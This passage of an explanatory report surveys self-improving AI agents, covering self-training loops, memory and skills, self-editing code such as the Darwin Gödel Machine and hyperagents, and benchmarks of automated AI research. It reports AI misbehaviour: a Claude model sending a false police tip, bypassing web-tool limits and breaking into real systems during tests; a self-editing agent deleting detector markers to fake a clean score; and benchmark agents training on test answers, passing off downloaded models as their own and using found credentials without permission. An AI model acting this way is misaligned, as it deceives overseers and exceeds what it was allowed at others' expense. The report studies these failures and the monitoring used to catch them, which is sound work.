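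The training also made the model better at running the loop, even though Lee and colleagues trained it only on doing projects. Its verdicts matched the outside judges' 73% of the time before training, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. To test its skill at designing workflows separately from its skill at carrying them out, they had the original model carry out workflows written by the first-cycle model. The results beat those from the original model's own workflows in 64% of comparisons. Because the model does part of the work of the update rule $f$ and became better at that part, this is recursive self-improvement in the strict sense, on a small scale.

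Judging caused less trouble than the software-repair experiments in the previous section would suggest. When Lee and colleagues replaced the original model with a stronger one as both judge and workflow designer, the loop found good workflows much sooner. Replacing only the judge helped less. Picking the better of two finished projects may be easier than estimating whether a single piece of code is right. The outside judges were also language models, so they may miss some of the same problems as the model they were checking.

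People kept control of the rest of $f$, as they did in Sun and colleagues' system.

| Role | SEAgent | Multi-Agent Self-Supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Set the goal | People | People |
| Supply tasks and environments | People chose the programs; Qwen2.5-72B wrote the tasks | GPT-5.5 wrote the 12 projects; people supplied the scaffold |
| Judge results | A model trained on GPT-4o's verdicts | The model in training |
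| Design the learning method | People | People, except that the model designed the workflows |
| Approve the new version | People, who stopped after three phases | A fixed rule picked the saved version with the lowest validation loss; people decided how many cycles to run |
| Choose what to investigate next | People, though the task writer chose the next lessons | People |

The rule for picking a saved version automates a small task that people usually do themselves. It tests how well each version predicts a few trajectories kept out of the training data, one for each project, which the model itself had ranked just below the 15 it trained on. The test can therefore detect a version that learned poorly from the training trajectories, but not whether those trajectories were bad examples to learn from.

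### Do the gains level off?

In most of these experiments, the gains level off. Sun and colleagues stopped after three phases because further practice brought little improvement. ByteDance saw some game scores flatten or fall, and in Song and colleagues' models, most of the gap between generating and verifying disappeared within two or three rounds. In *WebEvolver*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) describe a "stagnation point" as a general limit of web agents that learn by themselves. They attribute it to agents exploring too little of the web and making too little use of what their models already know about it.

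To get past the plateau, Fang and colleagues train a world model alongside the agent. The world model can stand in for a website during practice and let the agent preview an action before taking it. They report a 10% gain over earlier self-improving agents without help from a stronger commercial model. A plateau can thus reflect a shortage of useful practice rather than a fixed limit of the agent's model. But an agent that practises mainly against its world model could plateau again because of the world model's mistakes.

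The two cycles in Lee and colleagues' experiment are the best evidence against an early plateau. Unlike in the other methods, the judge and the workflow designer improve along with the agent, which could explain why the second cycle did better. Sun and colleagues, for example, kept the same judge throughout. A third and fourth cycle would be much more informative, particularly because agreement with the outside judges had little room to rise above 93%. Progress within a cycle was also unsteady, and much weaker workflows sometimes followed strong ones.

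Forgetting also limits repeated training. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SEAL, in which a model reads a passage and writes study notes stating what follows from it. Fine-tuning on these notes changes the model's weights, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write the kinds of notes that led to good answers. After this training, the model learned more from fine-tuning on its notes than on the passage alone.

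When Zweiger and colleagues trained the model on one passage after another, however, its answers about the earlier passages got worse. The same weights store everything a model has learned, so an update that adds one fact can disturb others. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. A shopping agent that updated its weights every night could learn a new shop's checkout and become worse at using an old one's. The decline might go undetected without continued tests on the old shop. Developers can reduce the problem by mixing old material into each update, but someone has to decide which material to keep.

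Similar interference may have occurred in the other experiments. WebRL's low score in one category could be due to forgetting, although the models in that comparison had different training histories. Sun and colleagues' agent did slightly worse when it practised on all five programs at once than specialist agents that each practised on one. Their solution was to train specialists and then merge what they had learned, which suggests that the order of training matters as well as the amount.

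### New abilities or better selection?

A rise in the success rate can mean that an agent has learned to do something new or that it now does more reliably what it could already do occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with a measure called pass@$k$, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$,

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k$$

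Suppose that a model has a 10% chance of solving each problem in a set. It solves 10% of the problems with one attempt at each, and almost all of them with 64. After training, it solves 60% of the problems on every attempt and never solves the rest. Training has made the model more reliable but narrower, since its score with one attempt has risen from 10% to 60%, while its score with 64 attempts has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

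Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) reported a similar pattern in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Models trained with reinforcement learning did better on the first attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had many attempts. On this evidence, the training mostly selected reasoning that the original model could already produce. Song and colleagues' smallest model also became less likely to give at least one right answer in many attempts.

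*ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) responded that the training in such studies had been too short. After much longer training on a wider range of problems, its model solved some problems that the original model had failed to solve in every one of many attempts. Repeated failure does not prove that the original model could never have succeeded, so results like these show that training can make very rare successes common, but leave open whether it can create abilities that the original model lacked entirely.

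Newer experiments with agents give some support to each side. In *WebGym* (2026), reinforcement learning raised the score of a web agent with eight billion weights from 26.2% to 42.9% on test tasks. The algorithm trains the model to imitate its successful attempts, so it cannot directly reinforce an action that the agent never takes. In Lee and colleagues' experiment, the original model handed work to another copy of itself in only one of 110 unprompted trajectories, and the second-cycle model did so in 87. The original could already delegate when a workflow told it to, so this part of the gain came from using an existing ability more often. But training also improved how well the model carried out the work. When the original and the first-cycle model followed the same workflows, the original won only 29% of the comparisons.

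The distinction between selecting existing abilities and learning new ones may matter less for an agent than for a single answer. If a task needs three steps and the agent gets each one right 10% of the time, it completes the task about once in 1,000 attempts, so practice on the whole task will almost never produce a success. If practice on easier tasks raises the success rate of each step to 60%, the agent completes the whole task in about 22% of attempts. Training only made the agent more likely to take steps it could already take, but completing the task is in practice a new ability. A curriculum of steadily harder tasks uses this effect, but it stops working when a task needs a step that the agent never takes.

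### Robots that practise

A robot can run the same loop, but the second step takes far more work. A software agent can restore a virtual computer to its starting state with one command, whereas a person has to retrieve a cup that a robot drops behind a table.

Google DeepMind's *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models* (Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues, 2025) dealt mainly with the third step, the scoring. In a first stage, a model learned from human demonstrations to imitate the movements and also to predict how many steps remained until the goal. If $d(o_t)$ is the prediction for the camera image $o_t$, the reward for the next movement is the reduction in the number of steps remaining:

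$$r_t = d(o_t) - d(o_{t+1})$$

A movement that lowers the predicted number of remaining steps from 12 to 9 earns a reward of 3. The rewards over an attempt add up to the first prediction minus the last, so the robot gains nothing by moving an object back and forth. The system also uses the prediction to detect when the task is finished. In the second stage, the robots practised and improved with light supervision, and some learned skills that were not in the demonstrations. Nobody had to write a reward for each task, but the method depends on how accurately the model estimates its own progress. The general models that Yang and colleagues tested in simulated homes overestimated their progress, and a robot that trained on such estimates would learn to produce scenes that only look finished.

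Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, involved people much more closely in training its model π\*0.6 (2025), which folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. The robots learned from demonstrations and from their own attempts. When a robot was about to fail, an operator could take control and show it how to recover. These corrections are valuable because demonstrations by skilled operators seldom include the kinds of trouble a half-trained robot gets into. People also recorded whether each attempt succeeded. A second model learned from these records to estimate how promising each situation was, and training used its estimates to favour actions that improved the situation. This training made the robots faster and more reliable.

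People in these experiments put objects back, took over when an attempt went wrong, and stopped movements that could cause damage. Software agents mostly don't need this help. Robots need more of it the more often they fail, so they need the most when they have the most to learn. If a person has to step in after each failure, 500 attempts require 100 interventions at a success rate of 80% and ten at 98%.

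Simulation removes the resets and the danger. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a November 2026 survey, lists several systems from 2025 and 2026 in which a model invents practice tasks in simulation and code or another model checks the results. One of them, OMNI-EPIC, has no fixed target. It builds on tasks the robot has learned, revises those it failed, and admits new tasks if a model of human interests rates them as interesting. Starting each task's training from what the robot had learned on an earlier task raised the success rate markedly.

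In OMNI-EPIC, a language model writes the code that checks whether the robot has succeeded at a task. These checks cannot distinguish a task the robot has not yet learned from one that is impossible in the simulated world, such as reaching a platform that no path leads to, and both end up in the same archive. A person would soon notice that the platform was out of reach, but the system may keep revising and retrying the task.

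### The cost of practising on live systems

Researchers training web agents face a similar choice between copies of websites and live ones. The copies run on the researchers' own servers, so a mistaken order has no real consequences. However, *WEBSERV* points out that agents sharing a server can interfere with each other and make training unstable. If one shopping agent empties the basket while another is checking out, the second may receive a failing score for a correct action. Live websites are more varied and stay up to date, which is why *OpenWebRL*'s agents practise on them, but other people own and rely on those sites.

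This process went wrong at Anthropic on 18 July 2026. Its model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out, which are the first two steps of the training loop. One page was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, where Claude filled in a form indicating that it might have information about one of the cases (Anderson 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*). Filling in a form is an obvious exercise for a system that generates practice tasks, but nothing in the page's structure distinguishes a harmless search box from a message to detectives, so the agent has to understand what the form is for.

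Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, listed this case as one of four kinds of unintended action. Claude had also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to bypass limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic described the real-world impact as minimal. Rijo (2026) nevertheless reports, in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, that the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that new monitoring software reliably catches such behaviour. Anthropic's report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of attempts it reviewed, so readers cannot tell how common the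 actions were.

More serious incidents had come to light earlier in the year. In four cybersecurity tests, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation broke into other organisations' real systems after a misconfiguration connected them to the internet. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately allowed internet access in its own tests of Claude Mythos 5, with the model's cyber safeguards off, and the model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs. Internet access is no longer the institute's standard practice, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The model's task in these tests was to break into something, so the rate is weak evidence of how an agent learning to shop would behave.

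People can no longer supervise practice at this scale without automated help. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search through about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning. Software flagged 9.2 million transcripts for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed them. The search found no further case as severe as the four break-ins. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four because it overlooked a set of transcripts with internet access. As of October, Anthropic was still checking the training environments in which Claude can reach the internet, so it did not yet know how often the less serious actions had occurred during training.

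## Experiments in which agents rewrite their own memory, skills and code

An agent can also keep what it has learned without changing the model's weights. The shopping agent, for example, could save a note about a shop or a script for its checkout page, or even rewrite the part of its scaffold that reads web pages. In the formula for self-evolving agents, the update rule $f$ would then change the memory, tools and code in $\Pi$ and leave the model unchanged.

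An agent can save a note in seconds, and a person who finds a mistake in it can delete it. A script for a new shop doesn't overwrite the script for an old one, so the agent avoids the catastrophic forgetting that comes with repeated fine-tuning. But a note helps only if the model finds it at the right moment and applies it correctly.

### Notes and skills

ReasoningBank, a memory system from 2025, has the agent judge each finished attempt and turn it into a few short lessons, whether the attempt succeeded or failed. Before a new task, the agent looks up the lessons that seem most relevant. Agentic Context Engineering, from the same year, keeps a growing playbook of advice in the model's prompt. It updates the playbook through small additions and corrections, because a model that rewrites the whole playbook each time tends to shorten it and lose useful detail. Models performed better with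 either method than without such a memory. However, ReasoningBank relies on the agent's own verdicts, so an agent that misjudges an attempt can save a bad lesson and apply it to later tasks.

A skill is typically a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when it needs them. *SkillsBench* (2026) tested whether agents can write useful skills by having one agent write them for a task and a fresh agent attempt the task with only those skills to help it. In all three combinations of model and scaffold, the self-written skills lowered the success rate, by 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points compared with having no skills. Skills curated by people raised it by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on agent skills, reports a smaller average loss of 1.3 points from self-written skills, apparently from an earlier version of the same test.

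*FinSkillBench* (2026) found much the same on investment tasks, and its setup may help explain why. Its agents had to work out what was worth knowing, write it down, reload it and solve the task, all within 12 turns. Nothing tested the instructions before the agent relied on them. Skills might work better if an agent could use them over many attempts and correct them.

In *Agent Plasticity* (Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2026), eight models played chess against a limited version of the program Stockfish. After every 16 practice games, each model read the records of its games, with feedback on the quality of its moves, and revised its notes, strategies and Python tools. Software checked that the new files ran before they replaced the old ones. The model then played 12 more games that it could not learn from. There were 20 rounds of revision, and the models' weights never changed.

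Claude Fable 5's score rose from 37.5% to an average of 73.3% over the last five tests, with a draw counting as half a win. Claude Opus 5 improved from 25.0% to 66.4%, and GPT-5.6 Sol from almost zero to 36.9%. Several other models stayed near their starting scores, and a few got worse. Each starting score comes from only 12 games, so the size of the gains is uncertain, but the best models were clearly writing something useful. They may have succeeded where the agents in *SkillsBench* failed because they had feedback and time to revise, or because they were stronger models. No experiment has separated the two explanations.

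The gains were usually smaller against stronger opponents and also depended on the game. In NetHack, a long dungeon adventure, GPT-5.6 Sol's average score fell from about 570 to 420 points, although it had learned well in the board games. Claude Opus 5 improved substantially at Go until the last round, when it made a faulty tool and its results dropped sharply. A saved mistake affects every later game until the agent notices and repairs it.

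Singh and colleagues also measured how cheaply each agent learned. If $S_0$ and $S_T$ are its scores before and after $T$ rounds, and $C_T$ is the cost of all the practice and revision, its average plasticity is

$$P = \frac{S_T - S_0}{C_T}$$

Singh and colleagues' main measure divides an agent's gain by its cost, counting both only until its performance levels off. Across chess, Go and the board game Hex, GPT-5.6 Sol gained 298 points per $1,000, Claude Opus 5 gained 233, and Claude Fable 5 gained 57, although Fable 5 reached the highest final level. An examination of individual mistakes found that the poor learners often had a relevant note or tool and didn't use it. The good learners generally used theirs, but some of the tools were inadequate or the agent misapplied them.

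Memory can preserve unsafe habits as well as useful ones. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents followed their safety training less reliably as they accumulated memories. Agents also introduced security weaknesses when they created and reused tools. Both problems affected agents built on some of the best models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro. For example, a shopping agent might note that purchases go faster when it doesn't ask for confirmation, and then skip that step for an expensive order too. Because the harm comes from what the agent has stored, a safety test of the model alone would miss it. Users have to keep testing the agent with its current memory and tools for as long as it goes on learning.

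### The Darwin Gödel Machine

An agent that can write tools for itself can also edit the program that runs it. The best-known system that does this is the *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). It replaces the proofs of Schmidhuber's Gödel machine with tests and keeps many variants alive, an idea borrowed from evolution. It started with a simple coding agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which newer models have long since overtaken. The agent had a command line and a file editor that could only replace whole files.

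The system ran for 80 rounds, each with five steps:

1. An archive holds every version of the agent so far that can still edit code. At first it contains only the original.
2. A selection rule picks a parent from the archive at random, favouring versions that score well and have few offspring.
3. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the record of a task that the parent failed and proposes one general improvement. The parent then makes that change in a copy of its own code.
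4. The new version attempts ten programming tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the strongest versions go on to a larger test.
5. If the new version works, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The selection rule gives version $i$ the weight

$$w_i = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(\alpha_i-0.5)}}\cdot\frac{1}{1+n_i}$$

where $\alpha_i$ is its score, from 0 to 1, and $n_i$ is the number of its working offspring. A version that solves half its tasks and has no offspring has a weight of 0.5, about ten times that of a childless version that solves a fifth. Once the better version has nine working offspring, its weight falls to 0.05 and the two are about equally likely to become parents. The search can therefore return to neglected versions. The line that led to the best agent twice went through a version that scored worse than its parent.

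On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real faults in Python software, the success rate rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. The best open-source agent designed by hand for the same model solved 51.0% of the same 200 tasks. The self-modifying agent made the sort of changes a software engineer might make. It learned to view and replace parts of a file, to retry if its answer had changed only the test files, and to make several attempts and have a model choose among them.

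Zhang and colleagues also tested versions of the method with parts removed, using SWE-bench and Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot, small test |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Original agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, only the latest version kept | 23.0% | 14.0% |
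| Best version always chosen as parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Without the archive, a single bad edit handicapped every later version. The third row is the most relevant to self-improvement. In that setup, the archive still accumulated better agents, but the original agent did all the editing. This setup achieved nearly two-thirds of the full system's gain on SWE-bench. Letting the improved agents do the editing added the remaining 11 points and raised the share of new versions that could still edit code from 32.5% to 51.3%.

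Picking the winner from so many versions makes the gains look larger than they are. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out how large the illusion can be when no new version is really any better. If the random error in each test score has standard deviation $\sigma$, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the expected false gain after testing $N$ new versions is

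$$\sigma\, m_{N+1}$$

where $m_n$ is the expected largest value among $n$ draws from a standard bell curve. For an agent that truly solves 20% of tasks, a 60-task test has a $\sigma$ of about 5.2 points. With 99 new versions, $m_{100}$ is 2.51, and the best of them will appear to have gained 13 points.

The 30-point gain on SWE-bench is well beyond that, and the strongest versions were also tested on 140 extra tasks. On Polyglot, the gain was about a third smaller on the full set of tasks than on the 50-task selection. The original agent scored about 14% on both, while the best version scored 38.0% on the selection and 30.7% on the full set.

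Another weakness of the comparison with the fixed editor is that spending was unequal. Both systems went through 80 rounds, but a run of the full system on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while a run of either main comparison cost about $10,000. Most of the expense in such systems comes from testing, and the full system produced more working agents to test. An equal-compute control would have given the original agent another $12,000 to spend on edits and tests. The extra money might not have closed the gap, since the original agent's progress had slowed early on, but the experiment can't rule out that it would have. Three full runs on Polyglot gave similar scores, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so a lucky run is unlikely to explain the result on that benchmark.

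Transfer tests measured whether the improvements carried over to other models and benchmarks. With a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent evolved on SWE-bench solved 59.5% of tasks, compared with 19.0% for the original scaffold. It also solved 28.9% of Polyglot tasks without having evolved on that benchmark, almost as many as the agent that had. The agent evolved on Polyglot transferred less well. It raised the SWE-bench score only from 20.0% to 24.5%, and with two other models its advantage on Polyglot shrank to just over one percentage point. Zhang and colleagues describe all these results as evidence of generality, but the evidence is much stronger for the agent evolved on SWE-bench.

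People still set the goal, chose the tasks and wrote the tests used to judge each version. They also designed the archive and the selection rule, which the agent could not edit. But inside a sealed environment, where a bad version could do little harm, software added new versions to the archive without human approval, and a model chose which feature to try next.

A side experiment showed what can go wrong when nobody reads the changes. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes made up a tool call, including a report that all the tests had passed, when it had run nothing. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to fix this. Their scaffold added special markers to the record whenever a tool ran, and a detector counted a false report if the model copied those markers into its own text. The highest possible score was 2.0.

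One version scored 1.67 without cheating, for example by removing imaginary tool results from the text. Another scored 2.0 after only two edits, but the model still invented tool results. Against explicit instructions, the agent had deleted the markers that the detector looked for. This was reward hacking by an agent that could edit part of the system that scored it. The researchers had hidden the detector's code from the agent, and they report that such cheating was more common when the agent could see the code. They caught this case by examining the edit, which gets harder as the number of edits grows.

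### Other systems that edit programs

Several other systems try to get more from each round of editing. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA), also from 2025, builds each new version on the best one so far. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) reports that SICA's score rose from 17% to 53% on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. When Zhang and colleagues used the same rule in their own system, it reached only 39.7%. The two experiments used different agents and tasks, so they don't establish whether an archive is worthwhile in general.

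The Huxley-Gödel Machine judges a potential parent agent by the performance of its whole line of descendants, a measure that *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) calls "clade-level metaproductivity". For example, an agent that scores 40% would be a better parent than one that scores 45% if it led to a version that scores 55% and the other's descendants were no better than their parent. This comes closer to selecting for the ability to improve than judging agents by their own scores. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* reports that the approach reached 56.7% on 60 SWE-bench tasks. With so few tasks, the standard error is about six points, so the result does not establish that the approach beats the Darwin Gödel Machine.

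Testing is the main bottleneck for all of these systems. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which used newer Claude models, still put the cost of a full run on SWE-bench at about $13,000. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, have a language model compare proposed edits in pairs before any agent runs them. A statistical model gives each edit a strength $\theta$, such that edit $i$ beats edit $j$ with probability

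$$\frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i}+e^{\theta_j}}$$

Only the most promising edits then go on to the expensive tests. The method beat earlier systems on the full Polyglot set with less computing time and money. It again uses a fallible model as a judge, but a mistake is less serious here because the programming tests still measure the candidates the model favours.

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, applies a similar search to programs other than its own. Gemini models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic test scores the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. One of these programs sped up a calculation used in training Gemini, so Gemini helped make its successors faster to train. People still chose the problem, wrote the test and put the new code to use. The search procedure itself stayed the same, and speeding up the calculation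 did not make a successor better at finding further improvements.

### Better at the task, or better at improving?

A system that edits its own code might be getting better only at its task, not at improving itself. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) separates the two cases by whether a change the system keeps alters how it produces the next improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine meets that condition because each edited agent may later edit itself, though the edits don't necessarily make it better at doing so.

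The record of a single run usually can't show whether a change in gains comes from the improver or from the state of the agent it works on. In round $t$, the improver $f_t$ works on the agent $\Pi_t$, and by the next round both may have changed. Suppose the first round gains 10 points and a later one gains 80. The improver may have become much better, or the agent may have reached a state in which any improver would gain 80 points. Gains can also shrink as the agent approaches a perfect score, even if its improver is getting better. Chen and colleagues proved that, when the state of the agent completely determines which improver it has, no number of such runs can separate the two explanations.

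A swap test can. Researchers save a copy of the original agent $\Pi_0$, let an early and a late improver work on it with the same budget, and compare the results:

$$g(\Pi_0, f_{\text{late}}) - g(\Pi_0, f_{\text{early}})$$

Here $g(\Pi, f)$ is the average gain that improver $f$ produces in agent $\Pi$ on tasks not used for selection. If the difference is positive, the system has become better at improving that agent. The test is fairly easy to run when the improver is a set of copyable files. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that removing what an improver has learned is harder when the knowledge is in its weights.

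Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursive self-improvement, and found 26 that claim to have produced a better improver. Of these, 23 report some relevant comparison, but only four compare an earlier and a later improver from the same starting point with equal budgets. An AI assistant did much of the initial classification and made many more errors than a human reader, but an independent coder checked all the comparisons between improvers.

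Three of the four tests favoured the later improver, and the fourth had mixed results. In a system called MetaRSI, the original improver added 4.9 points to an agent, and the updated one added 7.2 points to an identical copy. In another of the four, the experiment by Lee and colleagues, a model trained on its own research projects became better at writing workflows for the original model. So systems have become better at making improvements, but by modest amounts and usually after only one or a few updates.

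More commonly, researchers freeze the improver for a whole run, as Zhang and colleagues did by having the original agent make every edit. This tests whether letting the improver change improves results, and the findings vary. Freezing it lowered the Darwin Gödel Machine's score on SWE-bench by 11 points. In *SelfSearch* (2026), which also tested coding agents on SWE-bench, freezing it lowered scores by an average of 1.7 points with one model and 2.9 with another, and one line of agents did slightly better with the frozen improver. Most of the benefit in that system evidently came from accumulating good edits, which is possible with a frozen improver too.

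Progress that follows a self-modification is only weak evidence that the modification caused it. *Organon* (2026) describes an agent for scientific discovery that made no progress in seven of its runs until it had modified itself. But the agent typically made its first modification after four attempts, and never later than the eighth. The original version therefore had few attempts in which to succeed, and it might have made the same progress if it had continued unmodified.

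*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers the most direct evidence from self-editing code. Jenny Zhang had led the work on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which a model diagnosed failures and proposed improvements through a fixed step that people had designed for programming. A hyperagent removes this restriction by combining the part that does the task and the part that makes the edits into one program, which can rewrite both. In the main experiments, it could not change the archive, the selection rule or the tests.

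The hyperagents did about as well as the Darwin Gödel Machine on programming. They did better at designing rewards for a simulated walking robot and at predicting whether conferences had accepted research papers, where accuracy on new papers rose from zero to 71%. The starting score is misleading, because the original agent scored zero only by giving its answers in the wrong format. When the part of the system that makes improvements was kept fixed, the typical run stayed at zero on the papers. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had customised for each task scored 59%, which was not significantly different from 71% statistically, so the hyperagents had apparently worked out for themselves roughly what engineers would otherwise have supplied.

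They did so partly by building tools to manage their own improvement. One agent built a program to track scores across generations and a memory to store conclusions about earlier edits. In its notes, the agent recorded that one change had made the paper reviewer too lenient, and set out a plan to combine the strengths of two earlier versions.

To test whether such tools were useful elsewhere, Zhang and colleagues moved the hyperagents to grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze each improver, gave it 50 rounds, and measured how much better its best grader was than the starting grader. The original improver had a median gain of zero. Improvers from the customised Darwin Gödel Machine also gained nothing, while the hyperagents gained 63 percentage points.

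Chen and colleagues, whose literature search ended in October 2026, objected that this test moved the task-solving part along with the improver. The November version of the paper moves them separately. The improver alone produced a gain of 62 points and the task-solving part alone produced 10, so the result amounts to a successful swap test in an unfamiliar field. However, the baseline was low. The original grader scored zero because of its output format, as it had on the research papers, and the original improver usually failed to fix even that in 50 rounds. The experiment shows that a very poor improver can become competent, but not whether a competent one can make itself excellent.

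Acceleration would require each generation of improvers to beat the last by a growing margin, without simply using more computing power. The September 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings", but that existing studies do not establish reliably accelerating improvement. Zhang and colleagues say much the same of their own system. They gave the hyperagents 200 rounds of mathematics grading and let them keep rewriting their improvers. Hyperagents with earlier experience had a large head start, but they reached 64% accuracy and those that started from scratch reached 61%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

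## Tests of whether AI agents can do AI research

Agents that learn on the job tend to forget old skills when training changes their weights, and agents that keep notes often fail to use them. An AI system could avoid both problems by building its successor. The shopping agent's weights might never change after its release, but if the same model can find a better training method, write the code and run the training, the next model will be better at shopping. AI companies already improve their models one generation at a time, with people directing the research. If agents can do that research, AI could improve itself without any model learning after its release.

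*Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), a comment on work by the evaluation nonprofit METR, divides the feedback loop of AI self-improvement into three steps. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases the total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. Tests of research ability measure only the first step. An excellent automated researcher could still make slow progress if it had to wait for computing power to run its experiments, or if the remaining improvements were hard to find.

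### Training a small model

A base model has had only general training. Developers turn it into a useful assistant through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. *PostTrainBench* (2026) tests whether an agent can do this alone. The agent gets a base model, a target benchmark and ten hours on one H100 AI chip. It has to find or create training data, choose a method, run the training and decide what to change. In the first results, from March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, while models that companies had post-trained scored 51.1%.

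Newer agents have come closer. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports scores for agents that post-trained Qwen3-4B, a base model with four billion weights. The overall score is a weighted average of seven benchmarks, four of which appear here.

| Who did the post-training | Overall | Function calling | School mathematics | Programming | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base model) | 4.5% | 0.0% | 21.1% | 6.1% | 0.4% |
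| Kimi K3 | 30.3% | 0.0% | 76.4% | 58.9% | 28.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.8% | 47.0% | 51.5% | 29.0% | 37.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.5% | 93.5% | 75.0% | 56.1% | 13.6% |
| The model's own developer | 44.8% | 84.0% | 82.2% | 70.1% | 49.2% |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 79% of the gap between the base model and the developer's version. The improvement since March looks large, although the March figures cover several base models and so are not directly comparable. The agents' performance also varied by task. Kimi K3 did well at mathematics but failed completely at function calling, and GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on open-ended requests.

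The developers and the agents worked under different conditions. Companies can use far more than ten hours on one chip, but they have to produce a single model that does everything reasonably well, while the agent works towards one benchmark at a time. Within ten hours, an agent made a small model better at the function-calling test than the model's own developer had. This is still striking, because function calling is the skill that Salesforce built its action models around. However, the agent used training methods that people had already invented, and the model it trained was far smaller than itself.

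Researchers are now training models for this kind of work. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that generates many post-training tasks, so that agents' attempts at them can be used as training data. If a model learned to post-train from this data and then post-trained a successor to be better at the task than itself, that would be recursive self-improvement in the strict sense.

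Some agents cheated on *PostTrainBench*. Some trained on the test questions. Others downloaded a model that a company had already post-trained and submitted it as their own work, which would have outscored every agent in the table. Others found login keys for outside AI services and used them without permission to generate training data. Unlike the other two methods, this one may really produce a better model, although the agent had no permission to use it. Training on the test questions is worse for self-improvement, because a system that chose its successors by such scores could record steady progress while the models got no better at anything else.

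The problem affects more than one benchmark. When METR evaluated GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it had another AI system read the model's reasoning, and the review found many cases of cheating, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025).

### Agents and people on the same task

RE-Bench, which METR published in 2024, compares AI agents with human experts under the same conditions on seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. The human results come from 71 eight-hour attempts by 61 experts. With two hours per problem, the best agents of the time scored four times as high as the experts. The experts gained more from extra time. They were slightly ahead with eight hours, and they scored twice as high as the agents with 32 hours spread over several attempts.

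More recent tests show much higher scores on similar work. One Anthropic test measures how much a model can speed up a small training program. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program run about 3 times as fast on average. By April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview had made it run about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it run 4 times as fast.

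The size of such a speed-up depends on how inefficient the program was to begin with, and Anthropic warns against reading it as a gain in real training. The comparisons between models and with a person are more informative, because all of them started from the same code. But the human figure covers at most a day's work, and the experts in RE-Bench gained most from having more time. The test also suits an AI agent unusually well, because Claude can change the code, time it to see at once whether the change helped, and try again.

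METR uses a similar task based on the NanoGPT Speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. A restricted version of the speedrun was one of five tasks that METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 in September. In a later report, METR (2026) concluded, mainly from the speedrun, that Claude Mythos 5.2 was "a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks". METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, but was uncertain about this. Anthropic supplied some of the information behind that judgement and had a chance to edit the summary.

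METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a randomised pilot, tested how much a better model speeds up a person, which is a separate question from whether agents can do the research themselves. Participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus 4.6 group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compared the two models with each other, so it does not estimate how much faster either group was than people working without AI.

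### An open problem with a fixed score

In a project that Anthropic published in April 2026, AI agents had to find their own approach to investigating whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The question matters because people may eventually have to supervise models more capable than themselves. Several agents worked in parallel, proposing hypotheses, testing them and sharing what they found.

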